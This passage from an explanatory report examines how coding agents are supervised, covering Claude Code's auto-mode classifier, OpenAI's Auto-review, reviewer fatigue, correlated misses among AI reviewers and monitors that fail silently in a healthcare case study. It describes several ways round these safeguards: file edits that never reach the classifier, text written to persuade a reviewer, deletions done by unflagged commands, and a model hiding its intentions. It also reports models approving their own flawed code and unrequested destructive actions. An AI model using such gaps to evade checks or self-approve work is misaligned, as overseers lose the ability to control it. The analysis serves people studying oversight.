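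In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. For instance, when a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, the classifier counted this as consent to a force-push.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in April on 253 actions that changed something, using tasks that deliberately left the user's permission ambiguous. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through a high proportion of the unsafe actions, and 93 of the 253 (36.8%) never reached the classifier because they were file edits. An agent that can't do something with a shell command may be able to do it by editing a file.

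Ambiguous tasks are harder than average, so the result doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. The test also predates the August version. Anthropic's reason for skipping project edits was that developers can review and undo them through version control. That is true of a line of code, but not if something acts on the edited file before anyone reviews it. By November the classifier was checking commits and pushes for changes that would leak secrets when run, which partly addresses this problem.

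### Real sessions from May and June

Anthropic also compared sessions from actual use that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful the actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

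Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions there were or how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would be equally harmful overall.

Users also chose their mode, and some choose it according to the risk. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto explains that when he works on production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and verifies each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the dangerous work and would look worse even if people reviewed well. There is also a bias in the other direction. Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, which gives it more chances to do harm.

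A subtler problem is that using a model as the grader could bias the comparison in favour of auto mode. If the grader and the classifier miss the same kinds of harm, the classifier lets those harms through in auto mode and the grader doesn't count them. In manual sessions, a person may approve harms that both the grader and the classifier can recognise, and the grader counts those.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

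Almost all the favourable evidence on auto mode comes from Anthropic, which sells it. However, Anthropic let two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, attack auto mode, which stopped most or all of their attempts.

The testers in the main experiment weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose customers' orders were at risk might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and the survey of developers gives little reason to think high stakes improve attention. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch about 41%, less than half the automated check's rate.

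Careful reading is not a realistic alternative for many users. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off before the change, and 62% of users had at some point either done that or told the software to stop asking about a shell command. Anthropic said in March that auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has turned the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

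People and automated checks also fail in different patterns, which a catch rate doesn't capture. If a thousand companies met the same dangerous command, people at perhaps 136 of them would refuse it, and some of those people would warn others. A command that exploits a blind spot in the classifier could get through at all thousand, and nobody would notice until it caused damage. But Anthropic can correct a blind spot for everyone with one update, and there is no comparable way to correct fatigue among a thousand reviewers.

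In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and wants more independent confirmation that Anthropic has dealt with it. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step before running the tests. He would prefer to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that would cause harm if someone hijacked them.

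### OpenAI's version

OpenAI introduced a similar mode, called Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex can act freely within its sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its actions only when it requests permission to go beyond the sandbox's limits, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file outside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company:

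| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so the number of stops fell by a factor of more than 200. The reviewer also correctly denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task. That is close to auto mode's 89%, but OpenAI and Anthropic used different cases, so the two rates don't show which check is better. OpenAI didn't measure how many of the same cases people would have caught.

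OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what the reviewer should see. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls among the reviewer's evidence, while Anthropic withholds both. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check whether a job number came from a real query, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to persuade it. OpenAI's testers found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

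Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

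### What Anthropic still leaves to a person

When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended it for isolated environments. By September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* did not list isolation as a requirement, though it still described a sandbox as a useful extra layer. Auto mode was the default for individual subscribers and small teams in August. By late November, it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Unattended runs started by a script begin in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. In manual mode, Claude Code refuses any call in these runs that would need approval.

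Anthropic has consistently recommended that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But in one study, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice is consistent with that result only if people review a few important actions better than a stream of trivial ones. Yan's experiment and the 39% rejection rate for plans make that plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on production changes.

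A developer can follow the advice and keep using auto mode by adding an "ask" rule for the commands she wants to see. The rule matches the command's text, so it misses some variants. For example, a rule for "git push", which uploads code changes, doesn't catch the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push".

Anthropic has also moved one decision from an automated check back to people. In September the classifier decided whether Claude could delete critical locations such as the user's whole home directory. By November, Claude Code in the terminal asked the user instead, with a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't answer, it refuses the command and the agent carries on with something else, so an absent user no longer holds up the rest of the work. But the safeguard detects only particular deletion commands, so a program that emptied the same directory another way would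 not trigger this prompt.

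## Can people still supervise work they no longer do?

A user can answer a prompt about deleting her home directory without knowing much about the agent's work, but most supervision requires more knowledge. To judge whether a change to a shop's checkout is sound, a supervisor has to know the code, and developers have usually learned their code by writing it. When agents write it instead, supervisors may lose the knowledge they need to judge the work.

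### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, long before AI agents existed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to agents. It has four premises:

1. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases it can't handle.
2. Those cases are rare, and handling them takes skill and close familiarity with the system.
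3. People keep that skill and familiarity by doing the work.
4. The more the system does, the less work remains for people to practise on.

It follows that the more capable a system becomes, the less prepared people are when it needs their help.

The first two premises fitted coding agents fairly well in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 99 experienced developers. In 33 responses, developers described small or simple tasks as suitable for agents, and in one they described them as unsuitable. For complex tasks, the counts were 3 and 16. Agents have improved since, but the argument applies as long as some hard cases remain.

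The third premise carries most of the weight. If people could keep their skills by watching, they could supervise indefinitely.

Watching a process instead of running it also makes people worse at stepping in, and this happens faster than their skills fade. Researchers who study automation call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Part of the reason is that people who monitor have less situation awareness, meaning that they perceive less of what matters and understand less of what it means. A developer who has spent the morning working on the code that calculates a shop's discounts knows that she changed how prices are rounded and hasn't yet tested a refund. If an agent did the work, she may come back to a message that all tests have passed. She is as skilled as before, but she has to reconstruct the morning's work before she can tell what to check.

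"Out of the loop" here means that a person has lost track of the work, whether or not she can still intervene. Being able to intervene is of little use, though, if she can't tell when to do it.

### Does supervising wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to do her own work and also check the agent's. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. She develops approval fatigue, and over months of delegating she also loses the skill she needs to recognize what to refuse.

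They also describe a feedback loop through training. Suppose a tired developer approves any plan that reads well, and the company that trains the model counts her approvals as successes. Training then favours plans that read well. Later versions of the agent write more confident summaries and simpler plans, which invite less scrutiny, so she approves even more without checking. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the plans people approve differ from the plans that are correct.

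Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and don't demonstrate it in a working agent. Their best support is that people prefer and trust chatbots that too readily agree with them. They also observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and they worry that human feedback will therefore do less to correct models. But that shift would also weaken the loop, because careless human approvals can't distort training that doesn't use them.

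The steps of the argument rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Step | Main evidence | Does it come from agents? |
|---|---|---|
| People lose track of a process they only watch | Research on older automation | No |
| Skills fade when a machine does the work | Research on older automation, and studies of people using AI, for example to write essays | Mostly not |
| Supervisors tire and approve without reading | Developers' own accounts, and the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test | Yes |
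| Supervisors rely on shortcuts | Interviews with developers | Yes |
| Training rewards what careless supervisors approve | Inference from studies of chatbots | No |

So the evidence on agents is strongest for fatigue and shortcuts, which appear within hours or days, and weakest for the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge's conclusion depends on.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are reasons to expect slow adaptation, but they don't rule it out.

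Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that reading an explanation critically requires the skills that are fading, and that no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need overseers. The replies are that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that regulations require oversight now, and that even a well-aligned agent will sometimes fail. The reply about regulations is the weakest, because a legal duty to supervise doesn't show that people can.

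### How developers oversaw agents in 2025

Two studies from the summer and autumn of 2025 seem to disagree about how closely developers supervise agents. Huang and colleagues concluded that professionals keep careful control. Besides running a survey, they watched 13 developers with at least three years' experience work with agents for 45 minutes each. Nine of the developers, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change. They also gave the agents small pieces of work. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent do more than six at a time.

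For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it ran and reviewing the result. Monitoring was rare. Most developers never set out to follow the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it usually skimmed.

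When reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed files and summaries for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The rejection rates suggest that people read plans, but an approved plan is evidence about the code only if the agent followed it. One developer said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." In the shop example, someone reading a sensible plan to correct the discount and run the tests would have had no reason to expect the database to be emptied.

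The fourth shortcut helps reconcile the two studies. Three of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed were working on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent write the code. They didn't necessarily read it, but they watched what the program did and rejected some of the agent's choices. One developer in the Microsoft interviews had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". His review would be logged as complete, but he admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge Go code.

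Reading every line therefore means little without expertise. That fits Bainbridge's second premise, but neither study measured whether anyone's expertise was fading.

Both studies have limits. Huang and colleagues recruited survey respondents from people active on AI projects, and developers may review more carefully while a researcher is watching. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who mostly delegated small tasks, and so could often skip monitoring without much risk. Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the position paper that cites it, so the two aren't fully independent. We can't learn from either study how people supervise an agent that works all night.

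### Finished code, weaker understanding

An experiment with students gives more direct evidence about understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools and had them build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board. One tool was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

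After up to 50 minutes of work, the students answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it. They then had 20 minutes to add features, and this time everyone used the chatbot.

The agent's users built the first version faster and more accurately than the chatbot users, but understood it less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If scores followed a normal curve, the average chatbot user would have outscored about 79% of the agent's users. The agent's users did only slightly better at adding features, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the better code those users had started with.

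The agent also made differences in skill harder to see. Students who had done well on a preliminary quiz built better games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone's game worked with the agent, and only comprehension scores separated stronger students from weaker ones. A team that judges its supervisors by the code their agents produce could miss the same difference.

It is less clear how much this matters for supervision. Some questions tested whether students remembered which functions were in their code, which a supervisor can look up. Students who used the agent did clearly worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which is the type closest to finding a fault. The participants were all students, working on one small project with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The experiment shows that people take in less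 of a program when they don't write it, but not that they become worse programmers.

Using AI also seems to impair learning. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library were afterwards worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those who didn't.

### When output doubles

Even a supervisor who kept all their skills would have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one software company, whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

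| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |

Reviewers appear to have kept trying, even though the percentage of pull requests with a human comment fell. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the increase in reviewers. The number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

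The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. People did about as much detailed reviewing as before, and the extra work was approved without comment or went to automated reviewers. The constraint is how much people can review, so more skill would help only if it made them faster.

Public projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had dropped to 36% of their early 2024 rate on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other pull requests. Some of the latter probably contain untraced AI-written code, and the figures exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk. The median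 regular contributor submitted 183% more code over the same period, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

Review can also be missing where it seems most needed. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code were approved faster and scrutinized less than those from core members.

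Less review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about flat, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the skipped reviews would have caught little, or automated reviewers caught much of what people would have. He and colleagues warn, however, that these measures miss unfixed defects, outages and code that is getting harder to maintain. A team also has to notice a fault before it can undo the change, and fewer people are now checking the code.

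The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, so the size of AI's effect on output is uncertain. This uncertainty matters less for the finding about reviewers, who had to handle the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

### The reply from management

People have long managed work that they couldn't do or review in full. A finance director doesn't check every invoice, and the head of an engineering firm may never have designed a bridge. If delegation works in these cases, losing touch with the details shouldn't disqualify someone from supervising an agent.

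That is true as far as it goes, but such managers rely on supports that an agent's supervisor may lack:

| What a manager relies on | Does an agent's supervisor have it? |
|---|---|
| Whoever did the work understands it and can explain it | Only partly: the agent can give an explanation, but it may not match what the agent did |
| A record of what each worker does well | Partly, because a new version of the model may behave differently |
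| Workers who lose something if they do badly | No |
| Work at a pace that colleagues can check | Only if the team limits the agent's output |
| Outside checks, such as audits and customers' complaints | Yes |
| A detailed record of each step | Yes, often a fuller one than for people |

The first support matters most. The finance director can manage without knowing why a particular invoice is unusual because she can ask the accountant who entered it, who does know. If an agent wrote the code and nobody has studied it, there may be nobody who can explain it. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from a developer who wanted to make a small change, something like a font size, and first had to spend quite a while working out the agent's code.

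Bodkin and colleagues propose a standard that accepts much of the reply. No single person has to understand a whole project, but each important part must have at least one responsible person who can explain it without AI. They would test this with "comprehension audits", which resemble an oral exam. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, give its makers short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes. If the makers can't explain it, any release that depends on it has to wait until somebody can.

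Because auditors choose a sample, they don't have to examine everything. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Audits like this are good at revealing that a team has generally stopped understanding its work, but they could easily miss a single neglected component.

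There are precedents in regulated industries, such as the licensing exams that nuclear operators have to pass. Bodkin and colleagues admit that a reactor's principles are much better understood than an AI model's, so their standard doesn't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does. They designed the audits for leading AI developers, and nobody has piloted them. For an ordinary online shop, the cost would be hard to justify except for the few parts of its software that handle payments and personal data.

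### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies: deliberate friction, better selection of which decisions reach a person, monitoring of the supervisor, training, limits on workload, and roles that reward careful review. Their position paper draws these remedies from other research and doesn't test them on people who supervise agents.

**Friction** makes a person think before she approves. A developer might have to write down how she would fix the discount before she can see the agent's fix, or name the assumption on which her approval rests. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021, from work with older decision aids, that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such tools, and a team under pressure might switch them off. Two minutes of forced thought on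 each of the shop's 40 daily pull requests would take 80 minutes a day, so the team would have to reserve friction for the few that could do serious damage.

In the experiment with students, those who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. Reviewing edits may therefore help comprehension, but the groups had only seven and six members, and the first group had also scored higher on the preliminary quiz. Even that group understood less than the average student who had used the chatbot.

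**Rotation** would move people between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and doing it without one. Together with breaks and shifts, it addresses fatigue, and it doesn't depend on people noticing their own tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues base it on research about fatigue and automation, but report no trial with coding agents. They would also plant known errors in the agent's output and send supervisors who miss them for a break or retraining. This would at least measure how often supervisors miss errors, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff.

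**Practice without agents** directly targets the loss of skill. The closest test is by Balepur and colleagues, whose chatbot users had to write the code and understood it better. However, their study covered a single session, so it doesn't show how often people need to practise or whether practice on one program helps them supervise another.

The output lost by regularly working without agents may be acceptable. At the company that doubled its output, a developer who worked without agents one day in five would still produce about 1.87 times as much as before, instead of 2.09 times, if her output on each kind of day stayed the same. Agents may also lead some supervisors to work on code again. Managers' pull requests rose by about 86% when they adopted AI, more than those of any other group, though He and colleagues didn't measure how well the managers understood the changes they submitted.

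A company could test the idea by randomly assigning some teams to work one day a week without agents. After six months, it could plant the same faults in every team's pull requests and count how many each team caught.

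## What happens when the tests and reviewers are agents too?

Planted faults can test automated reviewers as well as people. At the company that doubled its output, automated reviewers took on part of the work that people had no time for. A supervisor in that position rarely sees the work itself. She sees test results, alerts, review comments and summaries, many of which agents now produce too.

Tests, monitors, review agents and summaries can all give good results when the work is bad. A test can miss a case nobody thought of. A monitor, such as those AI laboratories use to read their agents' written reasoning, may raise no alerts because it has crashed. A review agent can misinterpret the change it approves, and a summary can omit the step that went wrong.

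In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when agents rely on their own tests. They gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real Python projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents never learned the results.

On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Much of that drop would occur even if failures were independent. With a 5% chance of failure on each request, only 36% of 20-request chains (0.95²⁰) would contain no failure, though agents sometimes repair a mistake later. But a failure also made the next one more likely. Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake, and the next request then failed about twice as often.

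### A healthcare platform that agents built

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who had to rely on such signals. She had no formal training in software engineering, but used coding agents to build a live platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and runs access control, backups and audits in the background. She couldn't have written the code herself, so she couldn't realistically check all of it. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

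Nobody designed the workflow in advance. It grew through trial and error into the following routine:

1. The main coding agent reads a rulebook, the task lists and some saved procedures, because each session starts fresh.
2. The operator describes a feature and approves or revises the agent's proposed approach.
3. The agent writes the code, and the project's tests run.
4. A separate agent, which has no access to the development conversation, reviews the change.
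5. The operator tries the change in staging, a private copy of the platform.
6. If she approves, the change enters production, the live version.
7. Agents may propose lessons for later sessions, and the project stores those she approves.

She could also order wider audits by newly started agents. For difficult decisions, she could put the same question to a "council" of models from several companies, each of which answered without seeing the others' responses.

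The operator therefore delegated the coding and much of the technical review, but she still decided which lessons became lasting rules and what entered production. The system's architecture and file permissions prevented the agents from accessing production data.

She made her decisions at the points where an agent's output would begin to have lasting effects, so she was in the loop for each release and each new rule. This is stricter than letting agents improve their own harness without approval.

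### Four checks that failed

The operator was wary of her own tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. Her workflow included recreating particular failures on purpose to confirm that the matching tests caught them. Even so, several of the checks gave misleading results:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate events had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed.
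- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly attempted an automated repair, which disrupted the service.

The last of these did the most damage, but the pass rate may be the easiest to overlook. Suppose 10 of a platform's 50 checks have stopped running, and 39 of the other 40 pass. The report shows a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78% of all 50 checks have passed. If the one failing check also stops running, the reported rate rises to 100%.

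Ferris and Bonilla identify four concerns in these incidents, which can serve as questions to ask about any check. The case study didn't test the remedies suggested in the last column.

| Question | What went wrong | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does it observe the intended outcome? | Monitors checked backup events | Restore a backup and count the records |
| Did it run? | An audit stopped silently | Send an alert when a run is overdue |
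| Do missing results show? | The pass rate left out missing checks | Divide by the number of checks expected |
| What can it trigger? | A false alarm set off repeated repairs | Limit the repair to one attempt, then alert a person |

A check can do well on some of these questions and still be dangerous. Suppose the online shop copies its order database every night and keeps the last seven copies. A monitor confirms that a new file exists and then deletes the oldest one. After an agent's test run empties the tables, the next copy contains none of the old orders, but the monitor reports success. A week later, all seven copies lack the old orders, which are lost for good. The monitor runs every night and its results are visible, but it checks only that the file exists, not that it contains the orders, and it has the authority to delete the last good copy.

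### How much the case can show

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the operator's checks with four outside references: two lists of common web security risks, a list of 25 dangerous software weaknesses, and the relevant parts of the US health-privacy law's security rule. None of these references had been consulted when the checks were built. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%.

That is a good result for checks that grew largely out of incidents and audits. But the references are public, so the models may have learned from them in training. The comparison also records only whether a check addressed each item, not whether the check worked.

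The study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison group. The operator helped create both the system and its oversight, so her account may be too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the workflow reduced defects or that the platform was secure or legally compliant. Their study shows that checks can fail in these ways, but not how often they do.

The clearest failures involved things the operator couldn't see. She could try a booking page in staging, but she couldn't tell from looking at a backup whether it would restore.

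Cuadron and Gupta give some reason to think that an untrained person's check is valuable for the parts she can see. When they told agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Anyone who tries a feature and sees it misbehave can send that message. More detail helps. In a test with two models, naming the failing tests once achieved as much as about three rounds of saying only that the work had failed.

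### Why a second reviewer may add little

An obvious response to an unreliable reviewer is to add another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 faults, the first misses 100 and the second catches 90 of those, so 10, or 1%, get through.

This works only if the 100 faults that the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second than the rest. If the second reviewer misses half of them, 50 get through. If it misses exactly the same faults as the first, all 100 do, and the second review has achieved nothing. For two reviewers who each miss a share p of the faults:

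share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that judged the same items had an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. If ρ is 0.39, two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would both miss about 45 in 1,000, compared with 10 if their misses were independent.

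The same correlation limits how much adding judges helps. A panel of k judges, with correlation ρ between each pair, is worth about k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, so those nine judges were worth about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges worth about 3.5. Neither panel reviewed pull requests, so the exact figures may not apply to code review.

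Reviewers from one model family may share errors because their developer probably trained them on similar data with similar methods. A misconception that leads one model to write a fault may therefore lead another to accept it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model as the reviewer may therefore help less as models improve.

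Models can also be lenient towards their own code. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of their ten models to judge finished implementations, half of them wrong, without saying which model had written them. Three OpenAI models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but 37–52% of those by other models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. In the healthcare case, the agents that reviewed changes before release belonged to the same model family as the builder, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewers and the builder may have had the same blind spots.

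Still, a reviewer from the same model family can catch many flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that had proven security flaws and identified 70 as vulnerable. The test included no sound code, so it doesn't show how often the models would have flagged sound code as vulnerable.

In a developer's account on techtrenches.dev, a second instance of the model that had written the code found that any user could write to any chat by changing an identifier. But two such reviewers also justified hiding the "copy" button from logged-out visitors on the grounds that they should have read-only access. The developer pointed out that copying text is a form of reading. A fresh instance may catch a careless mistake, but is less likely to flag an assumption it shares with the instance that wrote the code.

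The most direct evidence on code comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They had eight models review the changes that had introduced 265 real vulnerabilities. Multiplying the models' individual miss rates shows how many vulnerabilities every reviewer would have missed if their errors had been independent:

| Reviewers | Expected if errors were independent | Actually missed by all |
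|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol, both from OpenAI | 28 | 59 |
| The four strongest models, from four companies | 1 | 24 |
| All eight models | Fewer than 1 | 23 |

GPT-6 sol missed 63 vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 sol caught only four of them, but would have caught about 35 if the two models' errors were independent. Combining models from different companies helped more. The best single model missed 58, and adding the three next-best models, each from a different company, reduced that to 24.

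Shared training can't explain all the shared misses, because some vulnerabilities are hard for any reviewer to find. Whatever the cause, agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence than multiplying their miss rates would imply. A different kind of check, such as restoring a backup or having a person try the feature, may catch more than another model reading the same code.

### Should agents replace human code review?

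In June 2026, Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argued that agents have made mandatory human inspection of code unnecessary. The essay draws on existing research and makes three claims:

1. Agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost. These goals are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes.
2. Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. People approve plausible code without real scrutiny, and the queue grows as agents write more.
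3. Human review no longer pays for itself in routine work. It takes 10–15% of developers' time at large organisations and often delays a change by more than a day, while the number of faults that only a person would catch is shrinking.

The second claim fits much of the evidence about people, including the company where reviewers couldn't keep up with doubled output. The first is harder to support. Monperrus relies partly on agents' progress on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The share agents could solve rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench uses existing tests to check the fixes agents write, so it doesn't measure how well agents can judge code without those tests. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether an implementation was correct, the models were right only 53% of the time, even though they could run the code and write their own tests.

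Agents did better in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 1,000 open-source changes that each contained a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and let the other half through. The best agent found 64% of the bugs that reviewers had let through, but missed about 20% of those they had caught. Overall it found 71.9%, while the best tested model from five months earlier found 47.7%. Together, the agent and the human reviewers would have caught 82.1%. Agents did considerably worse on two large private codebases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project.

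Differences between the two tasks may explain much of the gap between 53% and 71.9%. In the second test, an agent got credit if one of its top five suspected faults was the known bug, with no penalty for false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta's test required a single verdict and included correct code. Agents may therefore be quite good at giving a person a list of suspicions to investigate but poor at giving final approval, which they would have to do if nobody else reviewed the code.

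Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the kind of flaw it tends to write. The essay proposes using several independent agents, possibly based on different models, requiring them to agree, and having reviewers report when they are unsure. The results on the 265 vulnerabilities suggest that mixing models from different companies helps. But in the test on known bugs, combining reviews from three different models raised detection by only about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for three reviews by one model. Each approach cost roughly three and a half times as much as a single review. The same text can also mislead different models. In one task, all of them accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said it worked as intended.

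The healthcare case supports part of Monperrus's argument. The operator couldn't rely on inspecting the code, but still got a working platform. A person reading each pull request might also have missed the failures in the checks, since a list of changed lines doesn't show that an audit has stopped running.

However, the case is a reason not to treat agents' approval as sufficient. Monperrus would have a person step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk. But an audit that has stopped running won't report uncertainty, and a pass rate that leaves out missing checks could easily satisfy a threshold. The reports that replace human approval would themselves have to pass the four questions.

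Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Much of a platform that handles patients' notes would probably fall under that exception, so the proposal is closer to the operator's practice than the essay's title suggests. The main difference is that she approved every release, while Monperrus would have a person approve only some. Sorting the changes therefore becomes another check that can fail. If an agent classifies a faulty change to the backup monitor as routine, and a second agent from the same family agrees, no person will be asked to approve it.

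## How do AI laboratories supervise their own agents, and what did the 2026 incidents show?

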